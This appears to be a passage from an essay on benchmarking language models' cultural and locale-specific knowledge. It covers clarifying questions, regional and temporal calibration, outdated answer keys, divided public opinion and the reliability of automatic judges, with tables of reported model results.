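| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 0% | 0.65 |
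| Qwen 2.5 7B after training | 94% | 38% | 0.57 |

Training made the model ask more often but slightly lowered its asking score. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Their main test, AskBench, uses a simulated user, as VagueBench does, to check whether the model's questions are useful. Before training, the model had obtained every missing detail for 21% of its final answers, and 33% of its answers were correct. Training raised these shares to 68% and 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 57% right but had obtained all the details only 12% of the time. A model can therefore often guess correctly, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it noticed that something was missing.

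Some missing details also make no difference to the result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete workplace tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, but those rates alone don't show which model behaved best. The paper also sorts missing information by whether its absence makes the task fail, leads to a valid but unintended result, or does no harm. A test about customs needs similar labels so that needless questions earn no marks.

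When a question depends on location but doesn't give one, asking for it is only one good response. The test should also give credit for naming the assumed country or covering the most likely ones, with fewer marks the more users the answer would still mislead.

### Calibration by region and by time

A test should also report calibration separately for each region. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked two models to estimate, before answering each question, how likely they were to get it right. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

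| Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 19.5 | 7.1 |
| The same trivia in Marathi, an Indian language | 20.5 | 12.2 |
| Local facts, asked in Marathi | 42.1 | 37.8 |

Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4, but both models were far worse at judging their knowledge of local facts. Their confidence barely distinguished the local questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. When they rated their confidence after answering, the gaps on local facts fell to 28.7 and 25.5 points.

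Kale warns that locality may not explain the whole gap, because the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways. Many are about minor news that few people would know, such as which city a politician visited in 2023. But models were also overconfident on *MSQA* (2026), a test with questions written in several languages. When they claimed to be more than 90% confident, most models answered only 20% to 50% of its cultural questions correctly.

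To measure whether a model notices that its knowledge is out of date, a test can group questions by how long before or after the training cutoff a custom last changed. *LLMLagBench* offers a template, since it has about seven news questions for every week it covers. But a model that declines every question about events after its cutoff does well on a test made up only of new events, so a test of customs must also include ones that have stayed the same, in realistic proportions.

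The right level of confidence then depends on the rate of change. If rules of a certain kind change once a decade on average, about 14% will be out of date 18 months after the cutoff. A model whose answers were all correct at the cutoff should therefore be about 86% confident in them, provided it has today's date. Confidence of 99% would fail to account for the time since the cutoff, and 40% would be too cautious.

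Such comparisons need many questions. If a model gets 80% of 50 questions right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 400 questions, it is about four. Dividing a small test by region, date and subject would leave groups too small to compare.

### When the answer key is out of date

A test with well-designed questions can still give misleading scores if the correct answers have changed since it was written. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular tests of factual knowledge. They picked out questions whose answers change over time, searched the web for current answers and compared these with the tests' answer keys. For example, one test from 2023 gives China as the most populous country, but the correct answer is now India.

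In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers in the five tests' answer keys were out of date. Across eight models, 8% to 24% of replies to these questions were up to date but marked wrong. GPT-4o mini, one of the stronger models, had the highest share of such replies on four of the five tests. Outdated answer keys can therefore hide progress. For example, if 30 of 100 answers had changed, a model that knew only the old answers would score 100%, while a fully up-to-date model would score 70%.

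The search method was right only about 90% of the time in a manual check, so some of the apparent changes are probably mistakes. The study also covers mostly small models. But similar problems affect legal tests that don't record which version of a law they use.

Outdated background text worsens the problem. One of the five tests supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the test's answer key. With the passages, they matched the key more often than current facts, by 12 percentage points, so a test like this gives higher scores to models that rely on old documents.

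Answers in a test's answer key therefore need the same records of place, date and source as training labels. When a rule changes, the old answer can stay in the test as the correct answer to questions about the earlier period.

### When people in the same society disagree

Dates and places don't help when a question has several right answers. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) discusses a question from an earlier test, "What utensils do the Chinese usually use?", for which chopsticks are only one of the correct answers.

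*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises several tests, including *NormAd*, for treating the majority answer as correct and disagreement as noise. If 55% of a country's people approve of something, a test that marks only "acceptable" as correct penalises a model for accurately reporting that the public is divided.

The entropy measure also has to allow for divided opinion within a country. If opinion is split 55 to 45, the true entropy is 0.99 bits even after the question names the country. A model that knows about the split should remain uncertain, so a small drop in entropy is not an error.

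In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) tested whether models exaggerate agreement. They collected answers to World Values Survey questions from ten models, using six prompts for each of ten countries. For both the models and real respondents, they then calculated the share of the variation in answers that one common pattern could explain. A higher share means stronger agreement.

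On corruption, the models' typical answers matched people's for 80% to 88% of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but their typical answers matched people's for only 36% to 48% of questions. On happiness and well-being, the models agreed with one another less than people did. Some of the extra agreement is unsurprising, because ten models with similar training aren't a sample of a population. The method is still useful, because a model could give the majority view every time and fail to show that a large minority disagrees.

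Disagreement among graders can also come from a simple mistake. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined the 50 replies to Arabic prompts on which graders disagreed most. One prompt asked at what age a parent should let a daughter live with her boyfriend. Two graders gave the reply 1 out of 5 and the third gave it 5. The researchers classed this as an error because a rating didn't match the grader's written reason. Averaging the scores to 2.3 would have hidden the mistake, and if the graders had really disagreed, the average wouldn't have represented any of their views.

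A test should collect raters' reasons as well as their ratings, correct ratings based on mistakes, and keep the remaining disagreement in the answer key. It can then score a model by how closely the model's description of that disagreement matches the key.

### Grading open-ended advice

*Cultural Compass*, published in January 2026, describes an automatic test of open-ended answers. It begins by classifying each norm in six ways:

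| Feature | Example of the distinction |
|---|---|
| Culture | A country, a wider region or a subculture |
| Situation | Everywhere, or only at a restaurant |
| Who is interacting | Two people, or a person and an AI system |
| What it governs | Behaviour, belief or language |
| How it is expressed | As a description or an instruction |
| Why people follow it | Law or social expectation |

The third distinction affects how to grade a reply. An assistant can break a politeness norm in its own conversation with the user, but it can't break a table manner itself, only advise the user to do so.

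The test then works as follows:

1. For each norm, the researchers create 40 prompts by combining four kinds of request, five kinds of scenario and two versions, one that names the country and one that doesn't. In some scenarios, the user challenges the norm. In others, the norm is irrelevant, which provides a control.
2. The model being tested answers.
3. A second model selects the norms that apply to the prompt.
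4. A judge model decides whether the answer breaks them.

The researchers tried this on norms from *NormAd* with three models in May and June 2025. The table shows how often the judge found a violation.

| Model | Norms between people: country not named | Country named | Norms for AI: country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
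| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country clearly helped only Gemini, and only with norms between people. But the columns without a country are hard to interpret, because we can't expect a model to follow the norms of a country that nobody has mentioned. A fairer test would check whether the model asked for the country or stated an assumption in those cases.

The researchers did not check the judge's decisions against those of human experts, and automatic judges make many mistakes about culture. *ExCAM* (2026) trained a model specifically to find cultural errors. It was right 80% of the time, and GPT-5 did more than 10% worse. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 80% of both violations and acceptable answers, and 5% of a model's answers contain a violation. The judge would correctly flag 4% of all answers and wrongly flag another 19%, so the violation rate would appear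 to be 23%.

Researchers can estimate and correct for these errors by having people from the relevant culture grade a random sample of the same answers. The graders should vary in age and community, since a panel of students from one city could replace the judge's mistakes with their own local assumptions.
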